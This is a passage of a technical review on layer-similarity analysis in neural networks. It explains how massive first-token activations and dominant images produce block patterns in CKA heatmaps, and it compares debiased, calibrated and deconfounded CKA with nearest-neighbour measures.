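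Vision transformers don't always show the same pattern. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) mainly examined models trained on JFT-300M, a much larger image collection. It found fairly uniform similarity across layers, with high scores even between early and late ones.

Jacobs and colleagues found blocks in a range of vision transformers. They used cosine similarity to compare each token only with the same token at another layer. As with the tabular models, a few enormous activations can't dominate an average cosine, though a common offset can raise it. The explanation for the ResNet blocks therefore doesn't directly apply here.

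Comparisons based on nearest neighbours are harder to distort with a common offset or extreme images. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, took each image's nearest neighbour at one layer and checked how it ranked among that image's neighbours at another. A common offset doesn't change the distances between images, and an extreme image counts only once in the average. With 10,000 images and four large vision models, they found that similarity mostly fell as layers got further apart, but they also found zones of similar layers in the middle. In one model, trained to predict the next pixel, images had similar neighbours at nearly all layers.

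Some regions of high similarity in large vision models probably don't depend on dominant images. Mahaut and Baroni describe competing interpretations of these regions: they may be redundant, they may hold meaning shared across languages and kinds of data, or they may gradually build features that later layers need. They note that nobody has yet fully explained how the regions arise.

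## Massive activations and the first token in language models

In most language models, a few tokens, usually including the first, have activations hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal in a handful of dimensions. These tokens are the counterpart of the dominant datapoints in image networks. Their massive activations appear abruptly at an early layer, stay nearly constant through the middle of the network and disappear near the output. This pattern alone could produce a heatmap with a short first block, a long middle block and a short final block.

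### How a massive activation arises and fades

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations in Llama and Qwen models mainly to one or two early feed-forward sublayers. In the affected dimensions, the sublayer's output for such a token is roughly

$$\text{output}_k \approx \lambda_k\,(\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{h})^2$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the token's normalized vector, $\mathbf{s}$ is a direction that nearly all the affected dimensions share, and $\lambda_k$ is an unusually large constant for dimension $k$. The output grows with the square of the overlap between $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{s}$, so a token with ten times the overlap gets an output a hundred times as large. Few tokens overlap strongly with $\mathbf{s}$, so few spike. Because nearly all the affected dimensions share this direction, they spike together and in nearly fixed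 proportions.

The residual stream carries the massive activation forward, so later layers don't have to maintain it. The middle sublayers typically add values two to three orders of magnitude smaller in the same dimensions. Near the output, one or more sublayers cancel the activation by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

Shi and colleagues found that the jump happens at layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. From there through the middle layers, the first token's vector kept nearly the same length and direction, and it was nearly the same for different inputs, even though this model has no special start-of-text token. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the vectors of a model's high-norm tokens all point in very similar directions, whatever the token or layer. So in the middle of the network, these vectors look more like a constant than like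 representations of particular words.

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reported a related problem in earlier language models. In BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, one to five "rogue dimensions" out of 768 often dominated the cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine similarity. Removing one dimension from layer 11 of BERT changed the similarity scores so much that the new ones explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones.

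They also set individual dimensions to zero inside the models and measured how much the predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity weren't the ones that mattered most to the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer.

Some rogue dimensions affect cosine similarity much more than CKA. One dimension in XLNet's final layer averages 180, while the others average about zero. If its value were 180 for every token, it would push every cosine towards 1, but centering would remove it from CKA. A massive activation on the first token remains after centering because the other tokens don't have it.

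### How one token can dominate a whole matrix

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved how strongly one large token constrains a layer's activation matrix. Let $X$ have one row per token of a single text, without centering, and let $\mathbf{x}_0$ be the row of the first token. Then

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

- $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value of $X$. Its square is the most that the rows' squared lengths can add up to along any one direction.
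- $M = \lVert\mathbf{x}_0\rVert^2$ is the squared length of the first token's vector.
- $R = \sum_{i\neq 0}\lVert\mathbf{x}_i\rVert^2$ is the total squared length of all the other tokens' vectors.
- $\alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\neq 0}\lVert\mathbf{x}_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$ is the fraction of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction, where $\theta_i$ is the angle between $\mathbf{x}_i$ and $\mathbf{x}_0$. It lies between 0 and 1.

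The bound holds because $\sigma_1^2$ is the maximum over all directions, so it is at least as large as the value along $\mathbf{x}_0$, where the first token contributes $M$ and the other tokens contribute $\alpha R$.

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, the first has length 1,000, the others each have length 10, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. Then $M$ = 1,000,000, $R$ = 99,900 and $\alpha R$ = 999. The largest direction accounts for at least 1,000,999 of the total 1,099,900, or 91%.

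The researchers also used entropy, which measures how evenly the total is spread over directions:

$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of direction $j$. In the example, their bound limits the entropy to about 1.3 bits, compared with a maximum of about 10. This is true however the other 999 tokens are arranged. They could all point in different directions.

They measured the first token's norm and the entropy in Pythia 410M, Pythia 6.9B, LLaMA3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B on about 7,500 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. When the norm jumped, usually within the first few layers, entropy fell. Layer-to-layer changes in the two had an average correlation of −0.9 across the six models. In each model, the jump happened at the same layer whatever the input, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M. In Gemma 7B, the imbalance between the first token's norm and the others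 arose because the other tokens' norms shrank.

The jump also correlated, though more weakly (0.58), with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning.

To test whether massive activations cause low entropy and attention sinks, the researchers deleted the feed-forward output that creates the massive activation, but only at the first token. When they did this at the first layer of LLaMA3 8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the proportion of attention heads with a sink at the first token fell from 0.85–1.0 to zero. In Pythia 410M, deleting the output at layers 5 to 7 also raised the entropy, but the attention sinks remained. Massive activations therefore cause the low entropy in both models, but they aren't necessary for attention sinks in Pythia.

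The units in this result are a little unclear because the text gives the entropy in bits, while the plots show normalized entropy, which is usually a fraction of the maximum. If the value is 0.5 bits, one direction would still hold at least 89% of the total, but if it is half the maximum entropy, the rows would be spread over many directions.

### From the bound to CKA

The following derivation combines the component formula with a result from Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, who did not study CKA. It depends on what counts as a row.

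**Every token is a row.** CKA centers the matrix first. Let $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ be the average of the other tokens in a text of $T$ tokens. After centering,

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge \frac{T-1}{T}\,\lVert\mathbf{x}_0-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is the variation that separates the first token from the rest. When it makes up most of the total variation at two layers, the first token is an extreme outlier in both, so CKA between the two layers must be close to 1.

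In the numerical example, the component's share is still about 91%. In the earlier illustration with 50 small components, a share that large brought the score close to 1 if both layers had the component and close to 0 if only one did.

Using more texts doesn't dilute the effect. The first tokens of all the texts point in nearly the same direction, so they form one group, which makes up the same fraction of the rows however many texts there are. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses every non-padding token as a row, as Brown and colleagues did.

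Like any single outlier, the first token accounts for less of the variance in longer texts. To account for half the variance in a text of $T$ tokens, its norm must be about $\sqrt{T}$ times that of the others, which is about 32 times for 1,000 tokens. Many models easily exceed this, but GPT-2 doesn't. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the norm of GPT-2's first token is close to ten times that of the others. At exactly ten times, the first token would account for about 9% of the variance in 1,000-token texts and half in 100-token texts.

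**The rows are averages over whole prompts.** The average for a prompt of $T$ tokens is

$$\frac{\mathbf{x}_0}{T} + \frac{T-1}{T}\,\bar{\mathbf{x}}$$

Since $\mathbf{x}_0$ is nearly the same for every prompt, the first term is an offset that shrinks as prompts get longer. Centering removes it if all the prompts have the same length, but otherwise it can become the dominant component. With the norms from the example, the offset has norm 20 for a 50-token prompt and 5 for a 200-token prompt, while the rest of the average has norm at most 10. The layers in the block could then be similar mainly because they all separate short prompts from long ones.

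Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, encountered this offset when comparing short concepts. Averaging over all tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for virtually any pair of words, including random pairs. A single early token caused this, so Cárdenas Piepereit excluded the first position from the averages for models that read text from left to right.

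When the rows are last tokens only, as in Wolfram and Schein's comparison of 24 models, the matrix excludes the first token. The first token can still influence the last token through attention, but it can't dominate the score by itself. The last token could also be an outlier, because *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found extreme activations on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops and underscores. Removing only the first token from a matrix of all tokens may therefore leave other outliers in place.

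Two studies appear to conflict about Llama-3-8B, possibly because they measured different tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations reach about 8,000, and that in models with such large middle-layer activations, one or two components explain 50–90% of the variance in those layers. It also reports that Llama-3-8B's largest activations rise gradually to only 30–40, and that the variance is spread over hundreds of components at every depth. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found very large first-token activations in almost all of Llama-3-8B's layers. The two findings are compatible if *Model Internal Sleuthing* did not include the first token.

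### Where the blocks should begin and end

If massive activations create the middle block, it should start at the layer where they appear and end just before the layers that cancel them. Sun and colleagues list the sublayers responsible in several models. Converted to whole layers, their results give these predictions for a heatmap with every token as a row:

| Model | Layers | Massive activations appear | Later layers cancel them | Predicted middle block |
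| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4–5 | 27–28 | 5–26 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45–48 | 5–44 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35–36 | 7–34 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 | 7–39 |

The first boundary should be sharp, because the increase happens within a layer or two. The last boundary could be more gradual in a model like Qwen2.5 14B, where several layers together cancel the massive activation.

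Some published heatmaps look much like this. The one for Pythia 6.9B has a block of three early layers, a long middle block and a separate last layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Surfing the Activation Wave* found high similarity everywhere except at the first and last layers. In the closely related LLaMA3 8B, massive activations appear in the first layer and persist until the final layer.

Other heatmaps don't fit this explanation. *Surfing the Activation Wave* found several transitions and two large middle compartments in Qwen3-4B, where a single jump in activation size at layer 7 should produce one long block. This may be because the paper's filter removed many of the opening tokens.

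Anthropic's three-part heatmap is a clearer exception. Its rows are vocabulary directions, so a first token can't be an outlier among them. Its block structure must have another cause, perhaps real stages or a different dominant component.

### Heatmaps without the outliers

The obvious test is to remove the first tokens from the activation matrices, recompute CKA and see which blocks remain. Surprisingly, no published study appears to have done this for the layers of a single language model, even though it takes little compute. A few studies have done something similar.

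*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang et al., 2026) compared every layer of Qwen3-1.7B-Base with every layer of Qwen3-4B. The middle block of the CKA heatmap averaged 0.98, even though the two models scored 24.5% and 82.9% on a maths test. When the researchers removed the dimensions with massive activations and recomputed CKA, the best match for each layer of the small model moved closer to the layer at the same relative depth in the large one. However, layers 16 to 26 of the large model were still not the best match for any layer of the small one, and the two final layers had a CKA of only 0.38.

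This is good evidence that massive dimensions can flatten a CKA heatmap and hide the correspondence between layers. It doesn't show how much of a block inside one model would disappear without them. Removing dimensions also differs from removing tokens, because it discards whatever ordinary tokens store in those dimensions.

The average similarities that Gahtan and colleagues measured are another indirect test. When they normalized each token before averaging over a passage, so that the first token could no longer dominate the average, Llama-3.1-8B's layers became more similar. Massive activations therefore probably weren't the main source of similarity in that matrix, although they could still have created its boundaries. If the passages all had the same number of tokens, centering would have removed most of the first token's effect anyway.

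Normalization should work better against first tokens than it did against dominant images, which made up as much as a tenth of the test set. If the texts are 1,000 tokens long, first tokens make up only one row in a thousand, so they account for very little of the variance once normalization removes their larger norms.

A correction to *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) excluded such tokens, though it doesn't involve CKA. An earlier version had included the high-norm tokens that mark the start or end of a protein sequence. Removing them increased the effective dimension of the representations, but it still expanded and then contracted with depth, so the outliers had distorted the values without creating the overall pattern.

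For this test, researchers should run the model on the full text and then delete the first token's row, because removing the token from the input would change the computation. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that leaving out the special start token eliminated massive activations in Gemma-7B and two Gemma-2 models but made all the tested Gemma models worse at predicting text.

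### LLaDA-8B and an outlier it depends on

In LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, one dimension has very large values at every token position through roughly the first half of the layers. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, call this dimension a "super-outlier". They averaged the cosine similarity between each token's vectors at different layers over 128 text sequences of 2,048 tokens. Almost all the layers were highly similar, and some early layers more than 15 apart were nearly identical.

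When they set this dimension to zero in the recorded activations, the similarity fell, but LLaDA's layers were still more alike than Llama-3.1-8B's. Removing Llama's largest dimension barely changed its heatmap, but this is weak evidence about Llama's CKA heatmaps because the first token counts for only 1/2,048 of the average cosine.

The researchers also removed the same dimensions from the working models and tested them on a small set of GSM8K problems.

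| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA-8B | 83% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 79% |

Without the super-outlier, LLaDA just repeated words, so at least some dominant components matter to the model. But this doesn't show that the similar early layers form a stage. Conzelmann and colleagues compare the super-outlier to a constant bias, and many layers could depend on the same constant while doing different things with the rest of the vector.

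Some of the similarity between early layers seems to reflect redundancy. When the researchers removed half of each model's weights, LLaDA did 8.4% better if they cut more from the early layers than from the late ones, while Llama did 8.4% worse. They also trained two small models that differed only in their training objective, and the diffusion model reproduced LLaDA's pattern.

CKA should be less sensitive than cosine similarity to this outlier, because centering removes the part that is constant across tokens. Consistent with this, the linear CKA heatmap in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* shows a diagonal band for LLaDA-8B-Instruct. But that paper's cosine heatmap also has a diagonal pattern, so centering can't fully explain the difference between the two studies.

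### Do massive activations mark real phases?

In the "Mix-Compress-Refine" account proposed by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, tokens exchange information broadly in roughly the first 20% of layers. Massive activations then appear, and many attention heads focus on the first token, which contributes almost nothing to their output. Little information moves between tokens until about 85% of the way through the network. In the final layers, the norms become more equal and heads attend to specific tokens, such as the previous one.

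Changes in attention support this account. A measure of how widely each token spreads its attention soon dropped from 0.7–0.75 in the earliest layers to 0.3–0.4. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations worked best at 25–75% of the network's depth, while next-token prediction kept improving until the end. If this account is right, a block caused by massive activations coincides with a stage, and removing the first tokens from CKA would hide a useful marker of that stage.

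Their results also include a change in the middle of the compression phase. When they read answers to multiple-choice questions directly from intermediate layers, accuracy in the larger models stayed roughly flat until 40–60% of the depth and then rose sharply. They chose not to treat this rise as a phase boundary because massive activations neither appear nor disappear there. For the same reason, a heatmap dominated by the first token would not show it.

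On the other reading, massive activations are weak evidence of how the model processes the rest of the text. Sun and colleagues found that they could suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without making language modelling worse. They conclude that the two usually occur together because of how normalization is arranged in transformers, rather than because the model needs both. Similarly, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found that the first token's norm stayed between about 300 and 500 in a GPT-2 model without layer normalization, instead of rising to 3,600. If models can work well without massive activations, any processing stages they have can't depend on those activations.

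A single token can cause low entropy, so low entropy alone doesn't show that the other tokens are compressed. Showing that requires measurements of those tokens.

*Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support for a distinct middle phase. The researchers trained language models whose layers were narrower in the middle than at the ends. A two-billion-parameter model of this kind reached a loss of 2.726, compared with 2.751 for a standard model of the same size. Middle layers may therefore need less capacity than the others. But the narrowest point was three-quarters of the way through the network, and the experiment didn't test whether massive activations were related to the improvement.

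The most direct evidence about the other tokens comes from Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They trained linear classifiers to identify each token from its activation vector at every layer of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Tokens were easy to identify in the early layers, hardest around the middle and somewhat easier again later. Performance on sentence classification and retrieval also dipped or stagnated in the middle layers, but performance on clustering and reranking did not dip.

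Another test checked whether a sentence's representation was closer to a paraphrase or to a sentence with similar words and a different meaning. Models often did worse in the middle layers when representations were averaged over tokens, while performance typically levelled off with last tokens. The first token might explain part of this difference, because its effect on the average depends on sentence length. Swapping one name for another barely changes the length, but a paraphrase can be much longer or shorter, so averaging would make the paraphrase look less similar. The token-identification result doesn't have this problem, because those classifiers use one token at a time.

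So something does seem to change for ordinary tokens in the middle of the network, and it is unlikely to be just a side effect of massive activations. One of the models, in which every token can attend to every other, had a similar dip even though its entropy stayed roughly constant with depth.

The details also fit poorly with a single compression phase. Rizwan and colleagues found weak semantic performance at 40–60% of the depth and the best results usually in the last few layers, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the best classification results in the middle. The two studies used different models and tasks, which could explain some of the disagreement. But in both, the results change near the midpoint, far from the layers where massive activations usually begin and end. Removing the first tokens from the heatmap might reveal a boundary there.

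## Debiased estimators, null baselines and other similarity measures

Ordinary CKA also has a purely statistical fault. When it is computed on few inputs, it gives high scores even to layers that have nothing in common. Statisticians developed a correction years ago that fixes this, but it leaves most of the problems with dominant components in place, so a heatmap made with corrected CKA can still contain misleading blocks.

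### Why few inputs inflate the score

Suppose two layers with $p_1$ and $p_2$ dimensions contain independent Gaussian noise, recorded on $n$ inputs. Each diagonal entry of a layer's Gram matrix is the dot product of an input's activation vector with itself, so it is positive and close to $p_1$ or $p_2$. The off-diagonal entries compare different inputs, so they are negative as often as positive, and their typical size is only $\sqrt{p_1}$ or $\sqrt{p_2}$.

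In the numerator of CKA, the off-diagonal products roughly cancel because the layers are unrelated, but the $n$ diagonal products add up to about $np_1p_2$. The squared size of the first Gram matrix is about $np_1^2$ from its diagonal plus $n^2p_1$ from everything else, and the second is similar. Together these give

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{np_1p_2}{\sqrt{(np_1^2+n^2p_1)(np_2^2+n^2p_2)}} = \frac{\sqrt{p_1p_2}}{\sqrt{(n+p_1)(n+p_2)}}$$

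For layers with 4,096 dimensions, a common width in language models, the scores are:

| Inputs | Score for two unrelated layers |
| --- | --- |
| 32 | 0.99 |
| 512 | 0.89 |
| 4,096 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 |

Real activations don't spread their variance evenly, so their participation ratios $R_X$ and $R_Y$ matter more than the number of dimensions. If $C$ is the true CKA, meaning the score with unlimited inputs, the same calculation for Gaussian data gives

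$$\text{ordinary score} \approx \frac{\sqrt{R_XR_Y}+nC}{\sqrt{(n+R_X)(n+R_Y)}}$$

With 32 rows, as in *Surfing the Activation Wave*, two unrelated layers with participation ratios of 50 would have an estimated CKA of 0.61. The estimate would be 0.80 for two layers with the same participation ratios and a true CKA of 0.5.

The inflation can create a block even when all the layers of a network are unrelated. Suppose the middle layers have a participation ratio of 500 and the outer layers have one of 20. With 512 inputs, the similarity score is 0.49 between two middle layers, 0.14 between a middle layer and an outer layer, and 0.04 between two outer layers.

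### Removing the diagonal

The standard correction leaves out the comparisons of inputs with themselves. For each input $a$, let $r_a$ be the sum of its dot products with all the other inputs in the first layer, and let $t_a$ be the same sum in the second layer. The unbiased estimator of HSIC, the numerator of CKA, is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{a\neq b}K_{ab}L_{ab}-\frac{2}{n-2}\sum_a r_a t_a+\frac{\left(\sum_a r_a\right)\left(\sum_a t_a\right)}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right]$$

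The first term adds up the products of matching off-diagonal entries. The other two do the work of centering without bringing back any comparison of an input with itself. "Unbiased" means that the estimate, averaged over many random samples of inputs, equals the true value. Debiased CKA uses this estimator throughout:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_1(L,L)}}$$

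Its scores run from −1 to 1, and unrelated layers average about 0.

Debiased scores can still be noisy. The two layers in the four-photo example have an ordinary score of 0.5 and a debiased score of −0.5. The negative score doesn't mean the layers are opposites, since both separate the animals from the vehicles. Four inputs are too few for a reliable estimate, and a debiased score can be too high or too low.

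Nguyen and colleagues adapted the estimator for networks whose activations don't fit in memory. They computed HSIC on small batches of images and averaged the results before dividing, so that the expected values of the HSIC terms don't depend on the batch size.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* argued for using debiased CKA routinely. The researchers compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at pictures, using 720 images for fMRI and 1,854 for MEG. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so they no longer matched the images. Ordinary CKA gave matched and shuffled MEG recordings the same scores, and scored matched fMRI recordings only slightly higher than shuffled ones. Debiased CKA was about zero for all the shuffled recordings. For the matched recordings, it showed a small positive similarity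 with fMRI and none with MEG.

The choice of estimator matters much less with many inputs. Armenta (2026) notes in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* that the upward bias of ordinary CKA shrinks as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. With 25,000 inputs, ordinary CKA would be only about 0.08 between unrelated layers whose variance is spread evenly across 2,048 dimensions.

### Debiasing leaves dominance in place

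Debiased CKA estimates the score that ordinary CKA would approach with unlimited inputs. The component formula applies to that score too. If two layers share only one component, and it accounts for 90% of the variance in each, their debiased score will still be close to 1.

Sampling inflation is smallest in the layers most dominated by a single component, because their participation ratio is close to 1. With a participation ratio of 1.2 and 512 inputs, the formula for Gaussian data gives unrelated layers a score of 0.002.

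Nguyen and colleagues found blocks in image networks even with the unbiased estimator, using batches of 256 images and ten passes through the test set. The blocks nearly disappeared only when they subtracted the first component or removed the dominant images. Debiased CKA therefore rules out estimator bias as a cause of blocks, but it doesn't rule out a dominant first component, which best explains the blocks in these networks.

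A lone outlier is an exception because its enormous dot product with itself lies on the diagonal, where the correction removes it. If the first token in a 1,000-token text has a vector 100 times as long as the others, and the other tokens' positions in two layers are unrelated, ordinary CKA is above 0.99 but debiased CKA averages about 0. If a second token has an equally long vector pointing the same way, debiased CKA is almost 1, because the dot product of the two long vectors is off the diagonal.

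Debiasing doesn't remove the effect of dominant images, because a batch can contain several of them. At the rates Nguyen and colleagues found, a batch of 256 would contain about 28 dominant images for the wide ResNet-38 and 4 for the ResNet-164.

The exception matters for the Pythia heatmaps because Brown and colleagues computed a separate debiased matrix for each text, so each matrix contained only one first token. That token alone is less likely to have caused the blocks than it would be with ordinary CKA. A second token with massive activations, or a component that many tokens share, could still have caused them.

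### When the neurons are a sample too

Brain recordings cover only a small fraction of the neurons in a region. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, showed that this biases debiased CKA downwards. If the two full populations have participation ratios $\gamma_a$ and $\gamma_b$, and the researchers record $Q_a$ and $Q_b$ neurons, the expected score is roughly the true CKA multiplied by

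$$\sqrt{\frac{Q_a}{Q_a+\gamma_a-1}\cdot\frac{Q_b}{Q_b+\gamma_b-1}}$$

If two populations represent the inputs identically and each has a participation ratio of 300, recording 200 neurons from each gives a CKA of about 0.40 instead of 1. The denominator of CKA is too large because it includes comparisons of each recorded neuron with itself. Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that also leaves out those comparisons.

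Most layer-similarity matrices don't have this problem, because researchers record every dimension of each layer. It could arise if they kept a different random subset of neurons from each layer to save memory. Layers with high participation ratios would then lose the most similarity, which could weaken a block or exaggerate a boundary.

Even this corrected estimate of CKA is slightly biased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, proved that no estimator can remove the bias completely. Their argument uses two simple populations. Every neuron in the first responds to the inputs in pattern A. Each neuron in the second follows pattern A with probability $p$, and otherwise follows an uncorrelated pattern B. The true CKA is

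$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}}$$

A sample gives information about $p$ only through the number of the second population's recorded neurons that follow pattern A. With one recorded neuron, the average of any estimator is linear in $p$, because the estimator takes one value with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$. With $N$ neurons, the average is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $N$. The true CKA isn't a polynomial in $p$, so no estimator can match it on average over a whole range of $p$. The proof concerns sampled neurons, but the same reasoning works for sampled inputs.

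This limits what estimators can achieve, but it is less of a practical objection to debiased CKA, since Chun and colleagues found that the remaining bias was much smaller than the bias from sampling neurons.

Xiong and colleagues study a related quantity that does have an unbiased estimator. Centered Kernel Distance (CKD) measures the distance between the two centered Gram matrices, after dividing each by its number of neurons, instead of the angle between them:

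$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)+\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)-2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)$$

They proved that the variance of the estimate falls at least as fast as $1/M + 1/N$, for $M$ inputs and $N$ neurons from each system, however complex the inputs are. When they compared four image networks and six recordings from monkeys, CKD gave more accurate similarity rankings than CKA from small samples. One likely reason is that CKA also requires an accurate estimate of each system's overall scale.

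They don't claim that CKD is a better measure in general, and it would be a poor choice for comparing raw residual streams, because growing norms alone would look like a changing representation. If a layer doubled every activation and changed nothing else, CKA would be 1, but CKD² would be nine times the original layer's HSIC with itself. CKD also weights components by the square of their variance, so large ones can still dominate it.

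### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

In Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the correction comes from the data instead of a formula, so it works with any similarity measure. In their experiments it has these steps:

1. Compute the score $s$ for the two layers with their inputs correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix, so that each input lines up with a random input in the other layer, and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
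3. Sort the 201 scores, including the real one, from lowest to highest. The 191st is the threshold $\tau$, which unrelated layers would exceed at most 5% of the time.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as $s$, add 1, and divide by 201. This is the p-value.
5. Rescale the score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

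For noise with 512 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, $\tau$ is about 0.89. A raw score of 0.89 becomes 0, and a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.55.

Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated CKA closely matches debiased CKA, and the formula for the raw score suggests why. If both layers have participation ratio $R$ and their true CKA is $C$, the raw score is about $(R+nC)/(n+R)$ and the shuffled scores are about $R/(n+R)$. Rescaling then recovers $C$.

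A single outlier should make the calibrated score and debiased CKA disagree. Shuffling almost always pairs the outlier's row in one layer with a different example's row in the other, so the shuffled scores are low and the calibrated score stays near 1. Debiased CKA can be close to 0 for the same layers.

When researchers compare two models, they often report only the highest score among all pairs of layers. Deeper models have more pairs, so they are more likely to produce a high score by chance. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the inputs, using the same order for every layer of one model, and record the maximum of the recomputed matrix each time. They then calibrate the real maximum against the shuffled maxima. For simulated models made of pure noise, the highest raw CKA score rose as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128, but the calibrated score did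 not.

Calibration changed the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that neural networks develop increasingly similar representations as they become more capable, even when they process different kinds of data. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text. Linear CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for a nearest-neighbour measure stayed near 0.85. Much of the trend in CKA therefore came from larger models having more dimensions and layers, although a weaker trend may remain.

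Calibration is less helpful for deciding whether blocks in a single network are stages. It compares a score with what two unrelated layers would give, but almost any two layers of one network are related, because they process the same inputs and each layer builds on the last. The equal-sized residual updates that give cosines of $\sqrt{i/j}$ would also pass this test, despite having no stages. A high calibrated score therefore rules out sampling inflation and chance, but doesn't establish that the blocks are stages.

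The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which tokens from the same text are not. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data. When each token is a row of the matrix, a useful restriction would be to shuffle tokens only among those at the same position. First tokens would then still be paired with first tokens, so a component that only separates them from the rest would raise the shuffled scores too. Any similarity left after calibration would have to come from something other than that component.

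### Subtracting similarity already present in the inputs

Two layers can also agree because both preserve similarities that were there in the original images. Deconfounded CKA tries to remove this shared cause. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, compute a Gram matrix $K^0$ from the raw inputs and subtract the multiple of it that best fits each layer's Gram matrix:

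$$K' = K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K^0,K\rangle_F}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle_F}$$

They then remove any negative eigenvalues, because CKA needs a valid Gram matrix, and compute CKA as usual.

One test of deconfounded CKA compared the first layers of two ResNets. Heavy random noise had been added to both networks' weights, so the layers should have had little in common. Ordinary CKA was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned copy of it. Deconfounding reversed the order, as expected, giving 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained pair. These scores come from only 20 images and a biased HSIC estimator, so sampling inflation probably raised all four.

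In a larger test covering the whole network, Cui and colleagues checked whether they could use each measure to distinguish pairs of trained ResNets from pairs of random ones. In the fourth of eight groups of layers, they identified every trained pair with deconfounded CKA, but none or 28% with ordinary CKA, depending on how they made the random networks. In the last four groups, they identified no more than 4% with either measure.

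Deconfounding preserves the diagonal in comparisons between ResNet-18s trained from different starting points. Each layer still matches the layer at the same position best, as it does with ordinary CKA. This result doesn't show whether deconfounding would remove the large blocks in overparameterized networks. They would probably survive, because the dominant images' activations are far larger than their pixel similarity would predict, and subtracting a multiple of $K^0$ can't remove that excess.

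The method can also remove too much, because any useful information that later layers carry forward from the input is part of what they represent. This is a particular concern for transformers, whose residual stream carries the original embedding through the network.

### Counting shared neighbours

Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores large-scale geometry almost completely. For each input, find the $k$ inputs with the most similar activations at each of two layers, and count how many appear on both lists. The score is the average fraction that the two layers share:

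$$\text{overlap}(i,j)=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{x}\left|N_k^{(i)}(x)\cap N_k^{(j)}(x)\right|$$

Here $N_k^{(i)}(x)$ is the set of $k$ nearest neighbours of input $x$ at layer $i$. For unrelated layers, the expected score is $k/(n-1)$, whatever their width. With the ten neighbours and 2,048 texts that Wolfram and Schein used, this is about 0.005. As in Mahaut and Baroni's comparison of vision models, a few extreme inputs can't dominate the score.

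One of their examples shows how much nearest neighbours can change with depth. For an article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten nearest neighbours. Many of these articles ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so the layers may have been responding to that. By layer 30, Llama's ten neighbours were all different from those at layer 10, but six of them matched Gemma's neighbours at layer 40.

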